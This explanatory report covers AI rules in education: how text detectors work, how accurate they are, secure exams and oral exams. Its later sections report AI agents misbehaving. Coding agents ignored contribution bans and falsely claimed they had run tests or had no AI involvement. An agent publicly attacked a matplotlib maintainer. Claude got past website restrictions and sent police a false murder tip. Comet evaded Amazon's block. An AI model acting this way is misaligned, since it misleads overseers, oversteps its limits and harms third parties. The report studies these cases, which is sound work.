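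Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, tested 194 Harvard physics students, who learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. The students were motivated undergraduates and were tested soon after the lessons. The result is weak evidence about eight-year-olds, so it is compatible with Mamdani's claim about younger children, but it is a good reason not to extend the ban to older students without trying such tools.

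New York's high school policy resembles the GPT Tutor approach. The city has approved five AI programs, none of them chatbots, and chose some because they leave the thinking to students. Each student may use only one, for at most 45 minutes a week and with a teacher present. This works because the school picks the software. At home, a student who finds the hints annoying can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot.

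### How AI-text detectors work

To enforce a ban on chatbots for homework, a school has to examine the finished essay. Many schools use detection software, which comes in two main kinds.

Early detectors mostly measured how predictable a text was. A language model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and the detector combines these estimates into a score called perplexity. If the model gives every word in a passage a one in five chance, the perplexity is 5, and at one in fifty it is 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text scores low, and the detector flags anything below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more AI writing but also wrongly flags more people who write plainly.

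Newer detectors are usually classifiers, models trained on many texts labelled as human or AI until they can tell them apart. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used, is trained on pairs. For each human text, an AI writes another of similar length on the same subject, so that the detector can't rely on the topic. The developers then search for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and train it on more texts like them, as Emi and Spero explain in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024).

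Either kind gives a score, which a student has no way to check.

### How accurate they are

The first AI-text detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. It withdrew the tool that July because of low accuracy.

Some detectors also wrongly flagged non-native English writers far more often than native speakers. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by people in China for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that detectors treat predictable wording (low perplexity) as a sign of AI, and people writing in a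 second language use a smaller range of common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%, so honest writers could have reduced their risk of being flagged by using the banned chatbot. The sample was small, and the detectors date from early 2023.

Detectors have improved a great deal since. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on nearly 2,000 human passages and on matching passages by four AI models. The free detector was unusable because it wrongly flagged a large share of the human texts. The commercial detectors did far better, and Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse.

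Jabarian and Imas also suggest that an institution should first set the highest false positive rate it will accept, then check how much AI text each detector misses at that rate. Pangram was the only detector that stayed accurate under their strictest limit, 0.5%.

The table applies the formula from the start of the report to these rates, assuming 1,000 essays, 50 of them AI-written. The TOEFL row uses an assumed catch rate of 100%, which favors the detectors, and the last row uses an assumed 98% for "almost no errors". The Turnitin row uses 2023 figures from the company, whose software many schools already used to find copied text. Turnitin said it let about 15% of AI writing through to keep false positives under 1%.

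| Detector | False positive rate | AI essays caught | Correct flags | False flags | Innocent share of accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, 2023 | 9% | 26% | 13 | about 86 | 87% |
| Average of seven on TOEFL essays, 2023 | 61% | 100% | 50 | about 580 | 92% |
| Turnitin's own figures, 2023 | 1% | 85% | about 43 | about 10 | 18% |
| Pangram at the 0.5% limit, 2025 | 0.5% | 98% | 49 | about 5 | 9% |

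Even in the bottom row, about one in eleven accused students is innocent. If 300 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 294 of them and three or four human-written ones, so only about 1% of accused students would be innocent.

If 10,000 honest students in a district each write ten essays a year, even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 500 false flags, and someone would have to hear each case.

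Pangram's results may not carry over to schools. Jabarian and Imas tested it on news articles, reviews, blog posts, novels and CVs, which all differ from a 15-year-old's essay on *Macbeth*. They also compared human passages with AI-generated ones, while many students mix the two by having a chatbot rewrite a few clumsy paragraphs. As at the cancer journals, a correct flag on such an essay wouldn't show that the writer broke a rule.

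Students can also try to evade detection by rewording a chatbot's answer, either themselves or with software. Pangram held up well against one such tool in the 2025 test. But Pangram's developers have to keep up with every new model and rewording tool, and a school can't easily tell when they have fallen behind, because nobody reports the essays the detector misses.

### Whether teachers can tell

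Teachers may be worse than software at spotting AI text. In *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) entered 33 invented students for unsupervised online exams in five psychology modules at the University of Reading, in England, and submitted answers written by GPT-4. The markers, who didn't know about the test, raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions. These scored on average about half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers, although the real students did better in the final-year module.

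The 94% may overstate how often the answers fooled markers. A marker who suspects AI but has no proof may say nothing, especially if an accusation means a meeting and paperwork. But either way, the university gets no report of AI use.

People who often use AI for writing can be good at recognizing AI text. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, while people with little experience of AI writing did about as well as guessing. However, the five experts were paid to look for AI, and a teacher with 120 essays to mark has neither the time nor four colleagues to help. The study does suggest that a teacher who never uses a chatbot is badly placed to enforce a ban on one.

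### Accusations and disabled detectors

Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, and calculated that even a false positive rate of 1% would have meant around 750 papers wrongly flagged as AI-written. It also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector reached its scores.

Australian Catholic University dropped the same detector in March 2025. Australia's public broadcaster later reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said the figures were substantially overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. That is well above the share expected from the Turnitin row. Some of the difference may come from staff who acted on suspicion alone, or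 from students who had used AI in ways the rules allowed.

AI-text detectors can have a chilling effect on students who haven't used a chatbot, even after they are cleared. Holtermann (2025), in *A New Headache for Honest Students*, describes a student at the University of Houston-Downtown who got a zero after Turnitin flagged her work. She got her mark back by sending in notes and time-stamped drafts, and recorded herself for 93 minutes writing the next assignment.

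Some disputes have gone to court. Adelphi University, in New York, found a first-year student, Orion Newby, guilty of using AI after Turnitin flagged his history essay. He denied it and sued, and in early 2026 a state judge held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record. Most students couldn't afford to sue, so court rulings are a poor guide to the number of wrongful accusations.

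Schools are better placed in court when they have evidence beyond a detector's result. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that schools can penalise unauthorised AI use, The Decoder reports. Parents in Hingham, Massachusetts, had sued over their son's punishment for using AI in a history project, arguing that the student handbook didn't mention AI. The judge refused to order the school to undo the punishment, partly because the student had copied in citations to books that don't exist. The document's editing history also showed that he spent about 52 minutes on it, while most of his classmates spent seven to nine hours. The school had used detection software too, but it didn't have to rely on the result.

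## Universities: supervised exams and open assignments

Universities can't watch students write most of their essays. Some now supervise certain assessments, where they can enforce a ban on AI, and assume that students will use it in the rest. The University of Sydney's rules set out this approach in detail.

### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney sorts every assessment into one of two "lanes". Secure assessments (lane 1) take place in person under supervision. They include exams, tests during the semester, practical tasks in class and work placements, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. Open assessments (lane 2) include essays, reports, take-home quizzes and theses. Under *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, staff can't ban or restrict AI in open work, though a lecturer may advise students that a chatbot would spoil an exercise.

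Students must acknowledge the AI they use in open (Lane 2) work, according to the University of Sydney's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence*. Staff can check these disclosures no better than a journal can check an author's statement. But students have less reason than authors to hide their AI use, because acknowledged use is not an offence.

The University of Sydney (2024) announced that from the first semester of 2025 students could use AI outside exams and tests unless their teachers chose otherwise. The two lanes replaced that rule in the second semester, and teachers could no longer opt out of allowing AI in open work. Faculties had until the end of 2025 to map where each degree tests students securely, and 2026 to redesign courses and assessments around those maps. Sydney expected full alignment to take two or three years. In September 2026 it announced that it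 would give students ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, according to iTnews' *University of Sydney to roll out ChatGPT Edu to students*.

Sydney plans its secure assessments across a whole degree because supervising something in every unit (a course lasting one semester) would be expensive. In 2024 it ran about 1,900 exams and 460 semester tests, which would cover only about 35% of its 6,700 units even if each belonged to a different unit. Supervised class tasks and placements cover some of the others, but securing the rest would still take a lot of extra supervision.

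### The regulator and other universities

Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), commissioned *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* from Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025). They call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible" at present. They say staff can allow AI within limits, design a task so that AI use doesn't matter, or supervise students directly. They add that allowing any AI use usually means allowing AI to do the whole task, so the limits are mostly advice.

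The guidance also compares securing assessment across a whole degree with securing it in each unit. Planning across the degree needs fewer supervised tasks, but suits a nursing degree with a fixed sequence better than one in which students choose units from several departments. Securing each unit is quicker to introduce, and students must pass a unit's secure task to pass the unit. But it relies on dozens of separate tasks all being secure, and creates more scheduling and supervision work. A university can mix the two. The guidance isn't binding, but TEQSA announced in May 2025 that it would move from advising universities on AI to regulating them from 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* (2025).

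The University of Auckland, in New Zealand, is adopting two similar lanes, "controlled" and open, university-wide by 2027. *Two Lanes, One Question*, by the students' association AUSA, describes the old rules as a lottery in which one course bans AI, another doesn't mention it, and a third assumes students use it. From January 2027, UNSW, another university in Sydney, will require secure assessment of each degree's intended outcomes.

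### Rules that only tell students what to do

The best-known argument for this kind of change is *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025), which distinguishes discursive changes to an assessment from structural ones. A discursive change, such as writing "no AI" at the top of a take-home essay, tells students what they may do, so it works only if they know the rule, understand it and choose to obey it. A structural change, such as having students write the essay in a supervised room, alters the task itself, so it works whether or not they cooperate.

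*We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (Carrigan, 2026) summarises three bad assumptions that Corbin and colleagues think discursive rules rest on. Universities assume that students can apply abstract categories of AI use to their own work, that students will comply even when they could gain by breaking the rules, and that staff can tell whether they complied. The last assumption is the biggest problem, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’*. Many universities label assignments red, amber or green for AI use, but they have nothing like the police and cameras that enforce real traffic lights.

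The argument applies to Sydney too. Corbin and colleagues say that calling an essay "open" achieves little if the task stays the same. They want teachers to assess how students work as well as what they hand in, and to connect tasks so that each gives evidence about the others. The requirement to acknowledge AI use is also discursive.

Sydney's policy, TEQSA's guidance and *Talk is cheap* agree partly because they share authors. Liu works at Sydney and helped develop the two lanes, and both he and Dawson contributed to the TEQSA guidance. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent conclusions would be.

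Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, finds the thesis slightly overstated. He thinks most students may well want to learn and to follow the rules, and clear instructions help them do both. Rules also give staff and students a reason to discuss AI, and allow more precise misconduct procedures. These benefits come from students who would cooperate anyway, much as bans in open source projects mainly restrain people who read the policy. He also doubts that universities can assess how students work in large classes, where staff barely know them.

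### The AI Assessment Scale

Many schools and universities use a graded scale instead of a single rule. The AI Assessment Scale has five levels, which in the original version run from "no AI", through using it for brainstorming, to "full AI" (Furze, 2023, *The AI Assessment Scale*). A student told to stop at brainstorming on a take-home essay can have a chatbot write the conclusion as well, and the essay may show no sign of it. For take-home essays, the scale is a set of five discursive rules, four of which forbid something that staff can't see.

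Level 1 of the scale originally assumed supervision, handwriting or exam conditions, which limited students' ability to use AI. The University of Kentucky's *AI Assessment Scale* (2025) states the level as an instruction to students: "You must not use AI at any point during the assessment." On a homework sheet, where those conditions are absent, the same sentence is an ordinary technology ban.

The scale's creators largely accept the criticism. *How (not) to use the AIAS* (Furze, 2025) says that they never meant the current version as a security tool, and that a university relying on "a colourful piece of paper and a hopeful expectation" has no security. They dropped the traffic light colours in 2024 because detectors are unreliable and AI had become so common. *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) says the scale is meant to help teachers and students talk about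 appropriate use and to help teachers redesign assessments. Furze advises teachers to choose a level first and then change the task, the marking criteria and the evidence they collect to fit it.

This answers the objection for teachers who follow the advice, but not for a university that puts the scale on its cover sheets and changes nothing else. Furze reports that using the scale for security was the first major problem he and his co-authors identified among hundreds of examples. In *Beyond Scales* (Furze, 2026), he expects the two lanes to be misused as early versions of his own scale were. Some schools already cite the two lanes to justify high-stakes exams that they wanted to hold anyway.

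### One essay under three rules

A university that assigns a 2,000-word take-home essay to a class of 200 students can ban AI, require students to disclose its use, or allow it and then examine each student orally for ten minutes.

Under a ban on AI, a marker can tell how good an essay is but not who wrote it, and a detector's flag wouldn't prove that a student had cheated. Students who obey the ban give up help with their English, while those who break it may get better marks.

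Under a disclosure rule, the marker learns what honest students used AI for and can advise those who rely on it too much. But a student who had a chatbot write the entire essay can claim to have used it only for grammar. Even a true statement about AI use doesn't show whether the student understands the essay.

In an oral exam on an essay, the examiner can ask why the student chose a piece of evidence or what would change the conclusion. The student has to answer without help, since the examiner would see them using a phone. A student who can't explain the essay does badly, whoever wrote it. The exam resembles an accountability rule, except that the university checks whether students can answer for their work.

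| Version | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The essay's quality | Who wrote it, or whether the student understands it | None until staff suspect someone |
| Disclosure | The essay's quality and what students say they used | Whether the statements are true, or whether students understand their essays | A few minutes per statement at most |
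| Oral | The essay's quality and whether the student can defend it | Who wrote it, or whether the student can write one unaided | About 33 hours |

A student could have a chatbot write the essay, study it closely and rehearse likely questions with the chatbot. That student has still learned some history or biology, so the failure is small in those subjects. If the course is meant to teach writing, the university has to watch students write. Sydney treats an essay and the questions that follow it as potentially two tasks, one open and one secure, which makes clear that only the questions test what the student can do alone.

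Ten-minute oral exams for 200 students take 33 hours. Leaving five minutes between students for notes and latecomers would raise this to 50 hours, and a second examiner would double the staff time. If marking an essay takes 20 minutes, the class already needs 67 hours of marking, so even with one examiner and no gaps, the oral exams would add about 50% to that.

Examining 40 randomly chosen students would take under seven hours. By the deterrence formula, a one in five chance of an oral exam deters a calculating student only if the penalty is at least five times the gain. The university would also not learn how well the other 160 understand their essays.

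### Evidence on oral exams

In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) examined students on their own programs, submitted for a course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In a 16-minute text conversation, an AI examiner asked each student three questions about specific lines of their code and adjusted the difficulty based on the answers. A separate AI system graded the conversation.

The oral scores had no detectable correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but they did track students' average grades across their degrees (0.42). Nearly all the programs passed the automated tests, so the tests couldn't separate strong students from weak ones. This is fairly good evidence that working code no longer shows what a student understands. There is weaker evidence that the oral does, because students who write quickly and fluently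 may do well both in a text conversation and in their other courses.

AI examiners can also save staff time. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes two classes, of 36 and 37 students, who took spoken exams with an AI. One human examiner would have needed about 13 hours for the first class and 19 for the second. Exams in the first class averaged 22 minutes, and at that length a human examiner would need 73 hours for the class of 200. People still checked the AI's work, and a rule for identifying doubtful results flagged one of the 37 exams in the second class. The paper projects about 30 flags among 1,000 students at that rate, but one flag is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

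Human examiners have also handled large classes. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites earlier research on courses in which teaching assistants examined hundreds of students. Students from different demographic groups reported positive experiences, and their stress fell after the first exam. Ten assistants could examine the class of 200 in a little over three hours each. They would need a script, because examiners who improvise tend to be inconsistent. At a workshop for computing teachers, *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), scale was still the most consistent objection to oral exams.

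### Evidence on supervised exams

Supervised written exams are cheaper per student. England's regulator, the Office for Students, has recently questioned assessments in the sector as "not fit for purpose". Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, thinks returning to in-person exams would be the "worst thing" universities could do because they test students' skills poorly, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). Lodge and colleagues similarly warn that staff may fall back on timed exams because they are familiar. A three-hour exam can show that a student remembers the causes of a war, but not whether the student can plan a month's research.

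Exams also depend on keeping AI out of the room. An assessment expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) believes wearable AI has dealt a death blow to exams in their current form. Furze cites a 2026 paper by Corbin, Sharpe and Dawson, which explains that supervision works when using AI is separate from thinking and produces behaviour that somebody can notice. Smart glasses weaken both conditions. "Death blow" seems too strong while invigilators can still inspect glasses at the door. But Sydney already requires supervisors to be able to restrict smart glasses, rings and earpieces, and admits that such checks are costly, inconvenient and intrusive.

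### Costs for students and staff

Online students may lose the most. The University of Sydney defines a secure assessment as an in-person one, and expects that by 2027 all its online programmes will probably need some secure assessments. Students might go to an exam centre, a partner institution or a short residential course. Those who chose an online degree because they work, have young children or live far from campus would have to pay for travel and time off. Online oral exams would avoid this, but Sydney's *TL;DR* lists them among the assessments at risk from AI, and Lodge and colleagues point to deepfakes.

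Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students learn with the tools that universities now treat as a threat. A student who has spent two years drafting with AI dictation would lose it in the assessment that matters most. Universities can grant exceptions, but Furze warns that others may accuse these students of playing the system. The Mind File's *The off-ramp* argues that Sydney relies only on secure tasks to justify awarding a degree, so making open tasks inclusive doesn't make up for an exam that isn't inclusive.

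Sydney can allow particular tools in a secure assessment, and its framework provides for adjustments. This is better than a blanket ban, though it depends on students asking for help and proving they need it.

The rapid change has also caused problems for staff and students. Teachers at the Australian National University complained of too little training and warned of harm to disabled students and carers, according to IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese-language report. The University of Queensland held some oral exams in the evening and at weekends, which annoyed many students.

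### What universities have not measured

Sydney's framework, policy summary and 2025 plan contain exam counts and deadlines but no results on learning, cheating, or how disabled and online students fare. Lodge and colleagues leave each university to work out how to tell whether its approach is "genuinely assuring" learning. *Talk is cheap* argues persuasively that unenforceable rules can't guarantee what students know, but it relies on reasoning rather than a comparison of students under different rules. Universities could make that comparison by staggering the introduction of oral exams.

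The effect on learning matters most in open assignments, because students spend most of their time on them. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the following exam, and Sydney's students are allowed to use one for every open task. A secure exam would reveal the damage, but possibly a year or more later. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* notes that AI-driven browsers such as Comet can complete an assignment in a university's online learning system without the student's involvement.

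## AI agents under rules written for people

A student or lawyer who breaks a rule by submitting an essay or filing a brief could have read that rule first. This is less certain when the work is done by an AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps with little or no human direction. Somebody can ask an agent to fix a bug in an open source project, and the agent can find the code, change it and open a pull request without anyone reading the project's contribution policy. Unenforceable bans still restrain honest people who know about them, as when Bun's developers held back their change to Zig, but an honest person who leaves the work to an agent may never learn that there is a ban.

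A lawyer who cites an invented case can lose money and clients. An AI agent has neither, so any fine or loss of reputation has to fall on its operator, the person or company that runs it, who may be anonymous.

### Testing agents on contribution rules

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, July 2026) tests whether coding agents obey open source communities' rules on AI contributions. The researchers, who had earlier compared the AI rules of 67 open source projects, collected 455 rules from 102 communities and tested four kinds: disclosure, verification, refusal and handoff. Verification rules in this study require the agent to run certain checks. Refusal rules ban AI-generated contributions, so an agent can comply only by declining. Handoff rules reserve a step, such as opening the pull request, for a person.

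The researchers searched about 16,200 recently closed bug reports and requests to find simple problems to which one of these rules applied. Their test, RepoComplianceBench, uses 106 of these problems from 49 code repositories. An agent gets the code as it was before the fix, the project's policy files and a description of the problem, and must write a code change and a pull request description. The four agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

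The agents first worked without help. In other runs, the researchers added either the relevant rule or a one-sentence reminder to follow the project's AI policy to a file that the agents load automatically. When an agent broke a rule in a run without help, the researchers sent it one message that named the clause and asked it to correct its submission.

The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents. The last column includes the runs that complied without help.

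| Rule | No help | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not estimated | Not estimated | 0–33% |

Agents working without help opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, not counting tasks where the rule was already in a file they load. They broke the rule in 248 of the 347 runs, and in 242 of these they had never opened the policy. Projects make this worse by scattering their rules. An agent working on llama.cpp, a program for running language models, automatically sees the refusal and handoff rules but has to look elsewhere for the disclosure and verification rules.

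Showing the agents the rule improved disclosure for three of the four but made almost no difference to verification. Feedback worked much better. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of its unaided runs and in all of them after one feedback message. A project could get a similar result from a bot that reads each submission and replies with whatever is missing. This would not require punishing anyone, and the agent would not tire of repeated corrections.

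Bans did much worse. The full results include a few refusals, although the abstract says that agents never refused under any condition. GPT-5.5 declined in 1 of 30 runs after the reminder and in 3 of 30 when the researchers quoted the ban. After feedback that named the clause and asked for withdrawal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 7 of 30 contributions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 none of 30, for a total of 13 of 117. These exceptions would make little practical difference to a maintainer.

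Yang and colleagues suggest that agents follow instructions that add to their work and resist instructions that undo it, because developers train them to finish tasks and don't reward them for stopping. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it. They also conclude that stronger models are more stubborn, which the data barely support. Running in the same Codex software, GPT-5.5 withdrew no contributions and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two, and the researchers treat a difference of one or two runs as noise. GPT-5.5 was also the only model that ever declined when it saw the ban quoted.

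Even the results of zero refusals are imprecise. An agent that refused 11.6% of the time would still have about a 2.5% chance of never refusing in 30 runs, so the test can't rule out a true refusal rate of around one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. If the explanation about training is right, a developer could raise the refusal rate quite quickly by rewarding agents for declining.

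The test may also be a little harsh on the agents. The researchers counted a finished code change with a description as a submission, though nothing went to a real project. Many people review an agent's work before they send it, and no project forbids them to fix a bug in their own copy of the code. An agent that did the work and warned its user about the ban would arguably have served everyone well. But the agents seldom opened the policy, so they could seldom have given that warning.

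Some of the disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, a rival company's model. Agents also ticked boxes stating that no AI was involved, or wrote that all tests had passed when they hadn't run them. Leysen and colleagues' ICLR sample suggested that people hesitate to write a false statement in a mandatory section, but a project can't count on agents to hesitate. Yang and colleagues recommend that the software around the model insert the model's name, since it has that information.

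One recommendation is for projects that are serious about a ban to enforce it outside the agent, through an automated check that blocks merging, a compulsory human review, or a bot that closes AI-authored pull requests. But human review takes up the time that the ban was supposed to save, and a bot can close only the pull requests it recognises as AI-authored.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

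In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the change as clearly AI-generated and the account as an agent running on OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the task was open only to human contributors.

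Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the agent's pull request. According to Mossdorf in *WTF*, he referred to the agent's website in his explanation. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh answered politely that matplotlib reserves some tasks to bring in new programmers, and that speed is only one of its goals.

The agent's account later removed the post and apologised for breaking the project's code of conduct. Nobody could tell whether the agent or a person had written the apology, according to Particle.news' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack*. CoClaw's *Scott Shambaugh and the PR Rejection That Became a Reputation Attack* stresses how long it took an accountable owner to appear.

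The ban kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, and it was easy to enforce because the agent did not hide that it was an AI. But the ban gives the next operator a reason to remove the crab emoji and the website and present the agent as a person. A disclosure rule that accepts AI work if it is labelled gives operators less reason to do that.

The more serious harm was the attack, which a ban on AI code doesn't address. matplotlib's code of conduct covered the attack, and the maintainers could enforce it without deciding whether a machine had written the post. But their remedies, such as locking the discussion or blocking the account, barely affect an operator who can open another account for free. The agent's apology is also poor evidence of what it will do next time, and weaker evidence than a person's apology would be.

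An outsider also couldn't know whether the operator or the agent had decided to publish the post. If the operator told the agent to retaliate, this was ordinary harassment by someone using a writing tool. If the agent did it unprompted, the operator was at least careless to let it publish attacks on named people without anyone checking them. An accountability rule would hold the operator responsible either way, as long as someone could find them.

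### Claude's false tip to the police

The operator was easy to identify in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, because Anthropic was running the agents itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got past restrictions on outside websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies, or submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. The company said the cases had little real-world impact and that it had notified each agency.

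On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police web form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working on an automated test in which it had to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. The tip said that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, but the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

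Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These rules did not prohibit submitting forms. A person given the same rules would probably have known not to invent evidence about a murder, because people know many unwritten rules. An operator who can't rely on an agent to know them could instead let it only read pages unless somebody approves more. That restriction would also block many harmless forms.

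Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Most of the other cases were what the company calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one, Claude accessed data in a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. Like the coding agents that kept their contributions after reading the ban, Claude carried on with its task when it should have stopped. Because these incidents were selected, they show that this happens but not how often.

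The police learned about the tip only because Anthropic told them. The company found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and the police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a hobbyist's agent had sent the tip, probably nobody would have traced it.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. This amounts to a temporary technology ban on its own agents. Like New York's ban on AI in school software, it is easy to enforce because the institution controls the equipment. The company is also changing how it trains its models, but accepts that training alone isn't enough for now. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent checks, without which the public depends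 on companies to report themselves.

Laws against false police reports generally apply to people who know the report is false. Nobody at Anthropic knew about this report when the model sent it, and the law has no settled way to determine what a model knows.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon says it requires AI agents to be open about what they are, and that it told Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of its store. Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

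Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping agent in November 2025, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026, a federal district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Stockopedia reports that at a hearing in June, Judge John Hinderaker said the law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

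On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to apply the law to AI agents. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains why the court thought Amazon probably couldn't. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it. As the court understood it, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so it concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

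McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying that Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make people who use agents criminals. They limited the decision to this law and these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways.

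Holding the user responsible resembles holding a lawyer responsible for a signed brief, except that the lawyer can read the brief before filing it, while a shopper can't easily follow the instructions that pass between Comet and Perplexity's servers. Perplexity can also change the assistant overnight. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. He also thinks that a company that does more to help its users could become the responsible party itself, though the point at which this would happen is undefined.

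Amazon can still ban agents by contract, since the Ninth Circuit said its ruling did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

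Amazon had meanwhile blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's objections. Muse doesn't identify itself, and Amazon says it appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

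Conduct rules could deal with the objections about identification and passwords. The objection about personalised pages is harder to count as a harm to anyone but Amazon, since many shoppers would gladly skip the recommendations. Amazon's better argument is that a business should be able to decide whether to deal with an app that buys things on a customer's behalf, as restaurants do with food delivery apps. Open source projects claim a similar freedom to choose their contributors. But customers also have an interest, and Amazon doesn't normally decide which browser or screen reader they use.

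### Telling agents from people

Before a site can ban agents, it has to define them. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had also likened it to an efficient human shopper. The appeals court didn't decide which comparison was right. Any definition has to draw a line somewhere between filling in an address and choosing what to buy, and software companies keep adding features on both sides of that line.

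Agents are also hard to recognise. Some announce themselves, as the agent in the matplotlib case did, but a ban discourages disclosure. A site can guess from a visitor's behaviour whether it is an agent, but this works less well when the agent uses its user's own browser and login.

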